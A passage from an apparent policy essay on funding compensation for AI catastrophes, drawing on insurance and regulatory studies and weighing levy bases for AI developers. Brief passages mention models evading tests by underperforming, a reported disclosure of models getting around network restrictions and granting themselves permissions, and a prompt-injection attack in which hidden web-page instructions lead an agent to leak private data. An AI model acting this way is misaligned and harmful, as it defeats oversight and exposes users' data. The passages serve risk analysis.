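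The plan would still have left much of the cost uncovered. In the FCA's central estimate, firms that stayed in the market would have set aside £24.5 million in total, while the scheme had been paying more than £100 million a year for failed advisers. The rules would have applied to new firms, but a new firm with no complaints and no known problems would have set aside nothing.

Many advisers liked the principle better than the details. In its response, *CP23/24* (2024), the Smaller Business Practitioner Panel, which represents small firms to the regulator, supported making those who caused the harm pay for it. Actuarial Post's *Concerns raised over FCA capital deduction for redress plans* reports that PIMFA, a trade association, called the calculation guesswork, feared higher insurance premiums and argued that well-run firms would still be paying for bad ones.

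The FCA abandoned the proposal in December 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA confirms it will not take forward capital deduction for redress proposals*, 2025), so it is not known whether the plan would have worked. The FCA's consultation page, *CP23/24* (2023), attributes the decision to other regulatory changes affecting advisers and a shift in the regulator's priorities.

The regulator still questions new applicants about liabilities they may have taken on, and watches for such liabilities when firms sell their client lists. In 2023 it warned firms not to escape claims by restructuring, moving their clients elsewhere or paying out too much in dividends. A company that looks new may be an old business that has left its debts behind, and an exemption for newcomers would reward it for doing so.

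Other firms continue to pay. The FSCS's *Outlook May 2026* (2026) forecasts £108 million of compensation in 2026–27 for the group that includes investment advisers. Firms in that group will pay a £75 million levy, and companies such as banks and pension providers will add £28 million. Most of the rest will come from money left over from the previous year.

### Comparing the rules

This comparison over-represents surviving and well-documented schemes, because funds that collapsed early or never opened leave fewer records. Every scheme in the table is still operating. The existence of a rule does not show that it works, so Alberta's entry fee, for instance, might have made no difference to how many wells the association inherited. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without the rule.

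| Fund | Rule for newcomers or small members | Who bears a loss the newcomer cannot pay | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear pool | Small reactors do not contribute | Taxpayers up to $500 million, then victims unless Congress acts | No accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance |
| International oil spill funds | Importers of 150,000 tonnes a year or less pay nothing | Larger importers, up to a limit for each spill | The limit left *Prestige* victims short; exempt importers did not cause the gap |
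| British air travel fund | New licence holders have had to post bonds | The bond, then the fund | The largest loss came from a company founded in 1841 |
| US pension guarantor | Guarantees of new promises phase in over five years | Workers for the part not guaranteed, the fund for the rest | The largest claims came mostly from older promises |
| Alberta's orphan well fund | C$10,000 on a first licence, then the annual levy | Other producers, with government loans | Orphan wells rose from about 700 to more than 3,000 in four years |
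| US insurance guaranty associations | No entry payment; a share of later assessments | Other insurers, partly taxpayers, and policyholders above the claim limits | Claims paid after large failures, sometimes by insurers in other lines of business |
| UK investor compensation | No general exemption for small advisers; minimum capital and insurance | Other financial firms, and customers above £85,000 | 75 firms caused 95% of the cost of failed advisers |

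## Statistical studies of pricing, security and exemptions

In 1995 Michigan replaced a flat charge for insuring underground fuel tanks with premiums based on risk, while neighboring Illinois and Indiana kept their flat charges. Researchers could therefore compare accidents at similar businesses that paid for cover in different ways, which the history of a single fund doesn't allow. Other studies make similar comparisons using the dates when states adopted guarantees or the sizes at which regulations begin to apply.

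### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to prove that they could pay at least $1 million for a leak. Private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states set up funds to pay for leaks. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, but most of the money came from a tax of about a cent a gallon on motor fuel. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to buy private insurance from July 1995.

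Insurers charged far more for dangerous tanks. At one large insurer in 2004, basic cover cost $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20% to the price. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks in the three states to compare leak rates before and after Michigan's switch.

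| State | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall | Michigan's extra fall (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 1.53 (0.15) |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 2.18 (0.15) |

Leaks fell in all three states as owners closed old steel tanks or upgraded them to meet new federal standards, but they fell most in Michigan. Across about 26,000 sites, an extra fall of 1.53 leaks per 100 comes to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, that saved about $400 million.

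The comparison avoids a common problem in insurance research. Wheelock and Wilson found in 1995 that banks in Kansas's voluntary deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail than banks outside it, but it was unclear whether being insured made them reckless or the scheme attracted banks that already were. The tank funds were so cheap that nearly every owner used them where they existed, and every owner in Michigan lost that option at the same time. Careful and careless owners therefore could not sort themselves into different schemes.

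The premiums were also large enough to affect owners' decisions. Over 30 years, the premium savings from a double-walled tank had a present value of more than $5,300, while the tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early, and Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing the work forward cost about $2,700.

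About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The other half came from sites that eventually closed, which had been leaking at a rate of 18 a year per 100 active sites in Michigan, compared with 10 in Illinois. The two states lost a similar share of their stations, with the proportion still active falling from 90% to 34% in Michigan and from 88% to 31% in Illinois. The new premiums therefore seem to have changed which stations closed without changing how many.

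### Other explanations for Michigan's improvement

The small standard errors in the table reflect only mistakes in recording leaks, not the possibility that something else changed in Michigan around 1995. Only one state made the switch, so studying more tanks there would not remove this doubt.

Michigan also started with older tanks and a higher leak rate, so it had more to gain from the federal standards, which applied to all existing tanks from the end of 1998. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100. The actual rate was 2.56, so by this comparison the extra fall was about 0.95 rather than 1.53, and about 2,000 leaks were avoided rather than 3,200. The same calculation with Indiana gives an extra fall of about 0.75. Risk-based premiums still look effective, but the size of the effect depends on which comparison is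 fairer.

Owners may also have hidden more leaks once a report could raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the penalty for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's tanks each year. Buyers also normally test the soil before buying a site. An AI developer that conceals a dangerous incident may leave no comparable evidence for an inspector or a buyer to find.

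Gaps in the records are a smaller problem. Installation dates are missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana. The leak rates in the table do not depend on those dates, but the division between sites that stayed open and sites that closed depends partly on them.

Even if the switch caused the improvement, the premiums may not explain all of it. Insurers also steered owners towards approved maintenance companies and refused some customers. In 1997 one of three insurers would not cover a typical bare steel system from 1975 at any price. The study is therefore better evidence for private insurance as a package than for a public fund that only adopts risk-based rates. A public fund might also find it harder to refuse customers. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the researchers that state funds often paid for cleanups even when owners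 had broken the technical rules, because the funds put cleanup ahead of punishing the owner.

Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007. Michigan later set up a new public fund after its period of relying on private insurance. A 2012 law had created the Michigan UST System Cleanup Advisory Board, which included tank owners, to reconsider the system. Even if a risk-based premium reduces accidents, it can be hard to keep in place when the people paying it are small-business owners who vote.

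### When guarantees leave risk unpriced

If flat charges make firms less careful, risk should rise when a government introduces a guarantee with a flat charge. American states adopted insurance guaranty funds at different times, mainly between 1969 and 1982, so researchers can compare insurers before and after each law. Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996), in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that property and liability insurers held riskier investments after the laws took effect. The increase was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders, which gives some support to Trout's belief that a mutual would control its members better, though other insurers may also have been affected. States passed the laws during a period of high inflation and unstable markets, but the different adoption dates make it easier to separate the laws' effect from those conditions.

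Insurers can also exploit a guarantee by selling more policies. Bohn and Hall report in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* that more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they failed. The growth was greater in kinds of insurance where claims take years to arrive. Selling these policies gives a struggling company cash immediately and leaves the fund to pay the claims if the company fails. Bohn and Hall found less of this growth where regulators had more resources, which fits the view that some companies were gambling with the fund's money, though honest mistakes in pricing might also cause rapid growth before failure.

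Newer evidence casts doubt on one explanation for these results, that guarantees stop customers from caring whether an insurer is sound. The state funds cover only some kinds of business. *Market discipline and government guarantees* (Deng, Leverty and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compare how customers with and without a guarantee reacted to an insurer's financial condition. The guarantees made little difference overall. But when an insurer's rating from the agency A.M. Best dropped below A−, an important threshold, growth in its unguaranteed business fell relative to growth in its guaranteed business. Otherwise, customers without a guarantee seem to have watched their insurers little more closely than customers with one.

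This is consistent with the finding on investments, because managers may take more risk after a guarantee even if their customers never watched them. But it suggests that few customers would become effective monitors if they were denied cover. If an AI fund exempts some developers and leaves their customers without cover, it should not expect those developers to become safer merely because the customers know they are unprotected.

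Deposit guarantees affected customers more in the early twentieth century. The state schemes that followed the panic of 1907 insured some banks but not others nearby. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) used these differences, and the different dates of the state laws, to separate the effect of insurance from that of local conditions. Insured banks took on more risk and attracted deposits from their uninsured neighbors. When crop prices fell after the First World War, the insured systems collapsed with especially high losses.

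The deposits flowed most strongly to insured banks in counties where wartime crop prices had mattered most, according to a summary of the work in the Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits*. Banks mainly used the money to make new loans, so the insurance helped inflate a local boom. The main threat to this conclusion is selection. The states that chose insurance may already have been more exposed to farming, and where membership was voluntary, more ambitious banks may have been keener to join. Comparing banks in the same area deals with the first problem better than the second.

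The movement of deposits suggests that cover from an AI fund can be a commercial advantage. A hospital choosing between two similar models might prefer the one backed by a fund, even if its developer were less careful. This advantage is harmless if developers pay the right price for their risk, but under a covered exemption it could attract customers to the firms that are not paying.

### Risks that the charge does not count

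Some deposit insurers try to solve these problems with risk-based premiums. *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting* (Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven, 2002) compared 56 countries during the 1990s to see how far banks shifted their risks onto the public safety net. Explicit deposit insurance tended to increase this risk-shifting, but less so in countries with risk-sensitive premiums, coverage limits or coinsurance (where depositors bear part of any loss).

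Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence than Michigan's switch, because a government that charges risk-based premiums may also have better bank supervisors. The same researchers found that introducing deposit insurance did harm in countries with high corruption and little political and economic freedom. Good institutions may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of risk-based premiums.

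A charge can also reduce one risk while encouraging another. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many European governments introduced levies on bank borrowing, because a bank that relies heavily on borrowed money has less capital to absorb losses. A bank could respond, for example, by replacing €5 billion of borrowing with shareholders' money, then moving €5 billion from government bonds into property loans. This would lower its levy, but the riskier loans could leave it at least as likely to fail as before.

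Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2013) found in *Can taxes tame the banks?* that banks paying the levies borrowed less and bought riskier assets. For banks with plenty of capital, the safer funding outweighed the riskier assets, but for banks with little capital the two effects canceled out. In the later journal version, they report that any reduction in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability.

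Governments also tightened other banking rules after the crisis, and banks in countries with levies may have been responding to those rules too. This makes the exact effect of the levies hard to isolate, though it is less clear why stricter rules would push the same banks towards riskier assets. Similarly, if an AI fund charged only for training compute, a developer could use less compute and take more risk in how it released its models.

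### Bonds for small oil producers

Federal rules let tank owners use a letter of credit, a trust fund or a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum) to prove that they can pay, but most use insurance or a state fund, according to the EPA (2014). Oil and gas producers in Texas provide a better test of security, because a state law passed in 2001 required them to obtain a bond or similar financial backing. A producer with up to ten wells generally needed a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000.

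The law set the size of the bond with a simple formula, but private companies set the price. They based it on each driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association. The state could therefore get something close to a risk-based premium without estimating each driller's risk itself.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large producers responded to the rule. Large producers had more to lose in bankruptcy, so the rule changed their position less. Small producers' environmental outcomes improved substantially after the rule, and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

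This is good evidence that judgment-proof firms respond when they have to arrange security, as Shavell's theory predicts. But small producers may also have reacted differently from large ones to changing oil prices, especially if their wells were expensive to run. Boomhower could reduce this problem by using differences in the month when firms had to renew their licenses, and his online appendix includes further checks on exit, survival and entry.

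The result is also encouraging about where work goes when small firms shrink. Texas had many large producers with good records, so its oil production did not depend on any particular small company. If a bond pushed two of six frontier AI developers out of business, the remaining four might be safer on average, but customers would have fewer choices and the fund would have fewer contributors. Boomhower's finding supports requiring security from small developers that could cause large losses, but it does not show that every industry can lose small firms as easily as the Texas oil industry did.

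The bonds were tiny compared with what an AI laboratory might need. A company that guarantees $250,000 for a driller can investigate the driller and absorb the loss if it misjudges the risk. A company asked to guarantee $10 billion for an AI laboratory might refuse, and the requirement would then work as a ban.

### Whether new firms are riskier

Small firms and new firms differ, and most evidence about new firms comes from banks. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016) is a study of newly chartered American banks, written for the FDIC. American Banker's *Pre-crisis de novo banks were crowded out* reports that 1,042 new community banks opened between 2000 and 2008. As in earlier decades, new banks failed at higher rates and held riskier assets, such as construction and commercial property loans.

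Many of these banks opened shortly before the worst property crash in decades, so their failures reflect bad timing as well as inexperience. They were also more likely to open in places with many bank mergers. A new bank in another decade or town might have done much better. But new banks had also failed more often in earlier periods, so bad timing does not fully explain the failures.

Yom, in *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis*, describes new banks as sound in their early years, with large capital cushions and few bad loans, but more likely to fail eventually. Loans take time to go bad, and investors' initial capital hides the weakness for a while. A fund that set premiums from a new bank's first financial statements would therefore charge too little.

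The FDIC nevertheless planned in 2016 to cut the period of closer supervision for new banks from seven years back to its pre-crisis length of three. A shorter period makes it easier to open a bank, but it could end just as the bank's first loans begin to fail. This is a reason for an AI fund to base the end of any special treatment on evidence about the developer, not only on its age.

Failure depends more on capital levels among new banks than among established ones, so capital seems to protect new banks particularly well. This gives some support to higher security requirements for newcomers, but not to an entry payment on its own, because that money goes into the fund and leaves the newcomer with less capital.

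The tank study suggests the opposite about age. New gas stations had new tanks, which rarely corrode, and insurers charged them less than stations with old tanks. Newness raised risk in banking, where judgment takes years to develop, but lowered it in fuel storage, where equipment wears out. A new AI laboratory could resemble either. It may have inexperienced managers and untested procedures, but it has no ageing systems and may have hired experienced staff from an older competitor. These findings don't justify a rule that treats all newcomers as dangerous or all of them as harmless.

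### Farms that stay just below the limit

Exemptions can change how large a business becomes. In 2003, new rules under the Clean Water Act imposed stricter requirements on American livestock farms above certain sizes. For hogs, the main limit was 2,500 animals. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, looked for an unusually large number of farms just below the limits. Without the rules, the number of farms should change gradually with size, so a sudden drop at 2,500 suggests that farmers are avoiding them.

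There was no such drop before 2003, but there was a sharp one by 2007. An estimated 8% of potentially regulated farms near the limit had avoided regulation by staying just below it, and as many as 23% had in some states. The cluster of farms just below the limit appeared only after the new rules, so any preference among barn builders for particular sizes would not explain it.

Sneeringer and Key found that most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just below the limit, not from existing farms that shrank. An existing farm that goes from 2,600 hogs to 2,400 leaves expensive barn space empty, whereas a new farm can be built with a smaller barn. New entrants can therefore plan around an exemption more easily than established companies, and a legislator who looked only for established companies that were shrinking would miss most of the response.

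An 8% response near the limit is too small to defeat a regulation by itself, and the rules seem to have worked on the farms they covered. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) linked records of hog farms in Iowa to measurements of nearby rivers, and found that ammonia concentrations downstream of large farms fell by 6 to 8 percentage points after the 2003 rules. Rivers also collect pollution from other farms and from towns, so this effect is harder to measure than a leaking tank. Together with the evidence on avoidance, the finding suggests that a size limit can do some good even if some farms avoid the rules.

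The Iowa result depends on large farms causing much of the pollution. Waste rises roughly with the number of hogs, so a farm with 2,400 produces only slightly less than one with 2,600. Staying below the limit therefore keeps each farm's unregulated damage fairly small. Revenue predicts the damage an AI developer could do less well than herd size predicts a farm's waste, so even an 8% rate of avoidance might matter a great deal.

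### French companies with 49 employees

France appears to provide even clearer evidence that firms stay small. Companies with 50 or more employees have extra duties, such as setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. For a company with 50 employees earning €40,000 each, that would be about €46,000 a year.

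The estimate comes from an economic model of how firms choose their size. In the model, a large number of companies staying at 49 employees implies that crossing the limit is expensive. That inference is reasonable only if companies report their number of employees accurately.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) dispute this in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. They compared the size employers reported in tax documents with the size calculated from individual workers' social security records. The pile-up just below 50 appeared in the tax documents but not in the social security records. Many employers had apparently misreported their size, and the authorities seldom punished them severely. Comparisons of firms on either side of the limit also suggest it had little real effect.

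This criticism undermines the 2.3% estimate more than the general idea that firms respond to thresholds. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a summary for the Institut des politiques publiques, urges caution about estimates that assume companies comply fully with the law. A company can report a false number because it expects little enforcement, even if complying would cost it much less than 2.3% of its wage bill. The French economy may therefore have lost less output than first appeared, while workers at some larger firms went without their legal protections.

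A gradual phase-in can reduce the incentive to stop growing, but firms can still misreport their size. To detect false reports, an AI fund would need to check reported revenue or compute against records that the developer did not prepare, such as its cloud provider's records of payments received.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The evidence from Michigan and Texas differs on whether charging for risk drives out small firms. Michigan's gas stations closed no faster than those in Illinois, while small oil producers in Texas cut production. The most likely reason is the size of the charge relative to a firm's income. Insurance added perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a gas station's costs, which was too little to close a profitable one. The charge could be a much more serious obstacle for a small driller with expensive wells and a poor safety record. It would be more serious still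 for an AI developer whose premium exceeded its revenue, unless investors paid it.

The studies also disagree about how much guarantees matter. The early deposit schemes seem to have done great damage, but modern insurance customers barely reacted to guarantees except at one rating threshold. Depositors in 1915 could move their money to a nearby bank and had recently lived through a panic, whereas most people seldom examine an insurer's accounts. The effect of a guarantee therefore depends partly on how closely customers watched firms before it existed.

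The studies agree more closely that firms respond to whatever a rule measures. European banks reduced the borrowing that governments taxed, new farms opened below the size threshold, and French employers reported 49 workers, just under a threshold of 50. These responses did not necessarily reduce the harm that legislators cared about. Michigan's insurers based premiums on the age and construction of tanks, which directly affect leaks, so owners who responded to the premium made their sites safer. The choice of levy base may therefore matter as much as the levy's size.

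All of this evidence probably exaggerates the effects somewhat, because journals are more likely to publish a clear result than a disappointing one. It also comes from industries where good records were available, and badly run schemes tend to keep worse records and attract fewer studies.

### Why AI catastrophes are harder to study

Michigan's 26,000 tank sites would have had about 1,700 leaks a year at their earlier rate, enough to reveal a change quickly. Suppose risk-based premiums cut AI developers' yearly chance of a disaster by 23%, from 1% to 0.77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 26,000 years of experience from developers that paid the premiums and as many from developers that did not. Five AI developers would take more than 5,000 years to provide the 26,000 years of experience that Michigan's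 tank sites provided in one.

Fuel tanks also have features that predict accidents. In a California study that Yin and colleagues cite, more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. An insurer could learn a tank's age from a form and set a sensible price without knowing the owner's character. An AI fund has no past catastrophes from which to learn which features of a model predict them.

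An AI fund could instead study smaller, more common losses, such as claims for bad medical advice or leaked customer data. This would help it price everyday harm, but everyday AI errors may have little connection with the largest risks. A small fuel leak becomes a large one if nobody repairs it, so preventing small leaks also prevents disasters. But making an AI model more reliable for ordinary customers could also make it more useful to someone planning an attack.

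Researchers can learn more quickly whether a premium changes behavior than whether it prevents disasters. At sites that stayed open, the average number of tanks over 20 years old rose by 31% in Illinois after 1995 but did not change in Michigan. An AI fund could make a similar comparison by offering a discount for a particular safeguard to different developers at different times and checking when each adopted it. The results would still be uncertain with only a handful of developers, and the fund would need separate evidence that the safeguard worked.

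## What can be measured about AI developers

A fund can read revenue from a developer's audited accounts, but it has no similar record of how likely the developer's models are to cause a disaster, so it would have to infer that risk from something it can observe. The table compares five possible levy bases.

| Levy base | Can a fund obtain it? | How a developer could lower it | Link to catastrophic harm |
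|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | Move sales to affiliates or later years | Weak, because harm can occur before the first sale |
| Training compute | Partly, from cloud and chip records | Train on a larger model's outputs | Moderate, and weaker as methods improve |
| Measured capability | Yes, with access to the model | Make the model underperform in tests | Closest, though it measures ability and not likelihood |
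| Safety practice | Partly, through inspections | Write policies and not follow them | Plausible, but nobody has tested it on catastrophes |
| Incident record | Partly, mostly from the developer | Look for fewer problems, or report fewer | Unknown for rare disasters |

### Revenue and assets

Revenue is the easiest of the five to verify, but the figure can be badly out of date. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, which made its finances public. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. A levy of 0.7% on the previous year's revenue would have charged Anthropic about $32 million for 2026, compared with $232 million if the same rate had applied to its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

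Profit would be a worse base. Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Thezvi explains that most of this loss was an accounting effect, because the company's convertible notes rose in value along with its shares. Anthropic's cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, but it would have owed nothing under an EU-style cap based on net income.

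The fund also needs to know how much a developer could pay after a disaster. thezvi estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand but has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Suppose a company with $131 billion had a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of harm. If all its money went to victims, the fund would pay the remaining $69 billion, and the fair premium would be $690 million a year. If the company went bankrupt and its suppliers had equally ranked claims of $200 billion, victims would get only half its money, and the fair premium would be about $1.3 billion a year.

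### Training compute

Engineers estimate the number of calculations in a training run as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. But in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored close to GPT-4o, then one of the leading American models.

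A levy on compute would therefore undercharge an efficient developer. It would also undercharge a developer that used distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. Distillation can pass on much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost.

The figure is also hard to check, because the leading laboratories seldom publish it. Their contracts offer only a rough guide. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029, but these sums don't separate computing used to train models from computing used to answer customers. Cloud companies' records would help, but they wouldn't cover a developer's own data center, which inspectors would have to visit.

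### Measured capability

Capability is closer to what the fund insures, since a model that cannot find software flaws cannot use them to attack a power grid. But test results go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help is doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a premium based on a yearly test would be badly outdated before the next one.

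The tests are also reaching their limits. METR, a research organization that publishes the best-known measurements of task length, said in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A fund could still tell that a model scoring above 16 hours was very capable, but not whether it was twice as capable as a rival.

A single release can also change the risk abruptly. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Mythos to help ship 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A premium set from tests in January would not have reflected this change. Anthropic concedes in its IPO filing that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly,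 according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Short tests can make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses a dangerous request the first time may agree by the tenth, so Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations and repeated attacks. Testing can itself be dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have got around network restrictions and granted themselves permissions. A fund that paid for more testing would also have to pay for secure places to do it.

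### Safety practice

Some precautions are easy to check and have a clear connection to harm. For example, an AI agent is open to a simple attack if it can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages out, a combination security researchers call the lethal trifecta. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent reads them and sends the attacker the private data. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack.

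Filters that look for suspicious instructions are a weaker defense. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that these filters catch about 95% of known attacks. A filter that good would have only a 0.6% chance of stopping all 100 of an attacker's independent attempts. Trout and colleagues want insurers to give bigger discounts for defenses that block an attack by design than for filters. They note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25%.

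However, the company using an agent usually decides what it may read and send. A developer might supply the same model to a bank that removes one of the three abilities and a retailer that keeps all three. A discount for this precaution should go to the bank, which may not be a member of the fund. The precautions a developer controls, such as guarding its model against theft or testing it before release, are harder for an outsider to grade.

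Two independent groups published ratings of AI developers in July 2025, and their rankings agree only partly. The groups were the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and SaferAI, a French non-profit. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The institute then ranked Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in that order, while SaferAI ranked Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI last. The rank correlation for these five companies is 0.7, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least that well about 12% of the time.

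The groups also relied heavily on the same public documents, so even their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer can improve its grade by publishing a better policy, whether or not it follows that policy. The institute gave its lowest grade, an F, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu, but they had also published less about their safety work. The ratings predate all models released in 2026, and neither group could check its grades against actual losses. A fund might use such ratings to decide which developers to inspect first, but they are a poor basis for charging one developer twice as much as another.

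### Incident records

Car insurers routinely base premiums on past accidents. Doing the same for AI would charge more to developers that look harder for accidents, because they will have more of them on record. Suppose two developers each have 100 accidents a year, and one finds and reports 80 of them while the other finds and reports 20. A levy proportional to reported accidents would charge the first developer four times as much.

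Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of lawsuits already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is worrying because the public depends on developers to discover those risks. An incident-based levy would add to the problem unless the fund charged much more for a concealed incident than for a reported one.

Trout and colleagues tried to compare incidents with use. They built an index of incidents from news reports, lawsuits and the companies' own disclosures, and an index of use from user numbers, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 incidents rose almost fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. They repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45.

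This suggests that ordinary AI use is becoming more reliable, but a fund couldn't use it to set a rate. The index covers only three years and mixes real harm with misuse that companies prevented. Public incident databases rarely include the cost of an incident. A comparison within one company was much less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. But OpenAI may have become better at catching misuse, which is the same problem as with the two laboratories.

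### What insurers price and what they refuse

Insurers have to put a price on AI risk or turn it away, so their decisions are a useful test of what is measurable. Trout and colleagues propose this formula for a company that uses AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a bank's AI assistant has 20 million conversations a year, and one in a million leads to a $50,000 claim. The expected loss is $1 million. The insurer might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the risks of banking and 1.1 for the chance that many customers claim at once. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $1.47 million.

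Insurers often estimate exposure from a company's revenue, which Trout and colleagues consider crude. A firm that occasionally summarizes documents with AI may earn as much as one that runs thousands of AI customer service agents. They would rather measure actual use, as some car insurers track how far people drive. This works for common errors because 20 million conversations produce enough mistakes to count. For a catastrophe, the first two numbers in the formula are unknown, so adjusting the others does little to improve the estimate.

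Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see what the market covers. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. About 53% of those positions offered cover, 20% excluded it and the rest were ambiguous. The study relied mostly on marketing materials and regulatory filings, so its figures reflect what insurers claim to cover rather than what they would pay. Cover was most common for problems such as false statements by chatbots, copyright claims and leaked data, where losses are limited and mostly unrelated to one another.

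Trout and colleagues report that three developers account for more than 80% of business use. No public product in their survey insures against the losses that could follow if one developer's model failed at thousands of companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

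The largest policies are small compared with what a frontier developer might need. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the article's Wall Street Journal reporter that big developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic, as a buyer, describes the same shortage. Its IPO filing states that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, IT Masters Mag reports. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company's warning that its insurance and contractual protections "may be insufficient".

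Many insurers are preparing to leave the market. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 American states, though few policies contain them so far, according to Bloomberg Law. Many insurers can use three standard forms. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest form removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising claims arising from generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising claims, such as defamation, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

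These exclusions apply equally to careful and reckless companies, so they don't rank companies by risk. Most existing cover doesn't rank them either. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in ordinary policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times, so insurers collected no separate premium for it. An AI fund could copy insurers' methods for pricing everyday errors, but the market has no price for the worst case at a frontier laboratory.

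### Who falls below $500 million

California and New York apply their toughest rules only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Several laboratories have raised far more than that from investors while earning little or nothing. The figures in the table will have changed since the dates given, because these companies raise money often and can grow quickly.

| Developer | Money raised | Revenue |
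|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (US) | About $3 billion by April 2025 | None; no product |
| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | $2 billion in July 2025 | Not published; first product in October 2025 |
| Reflection AI (US) | $2 billion in October 2025 | Not published |
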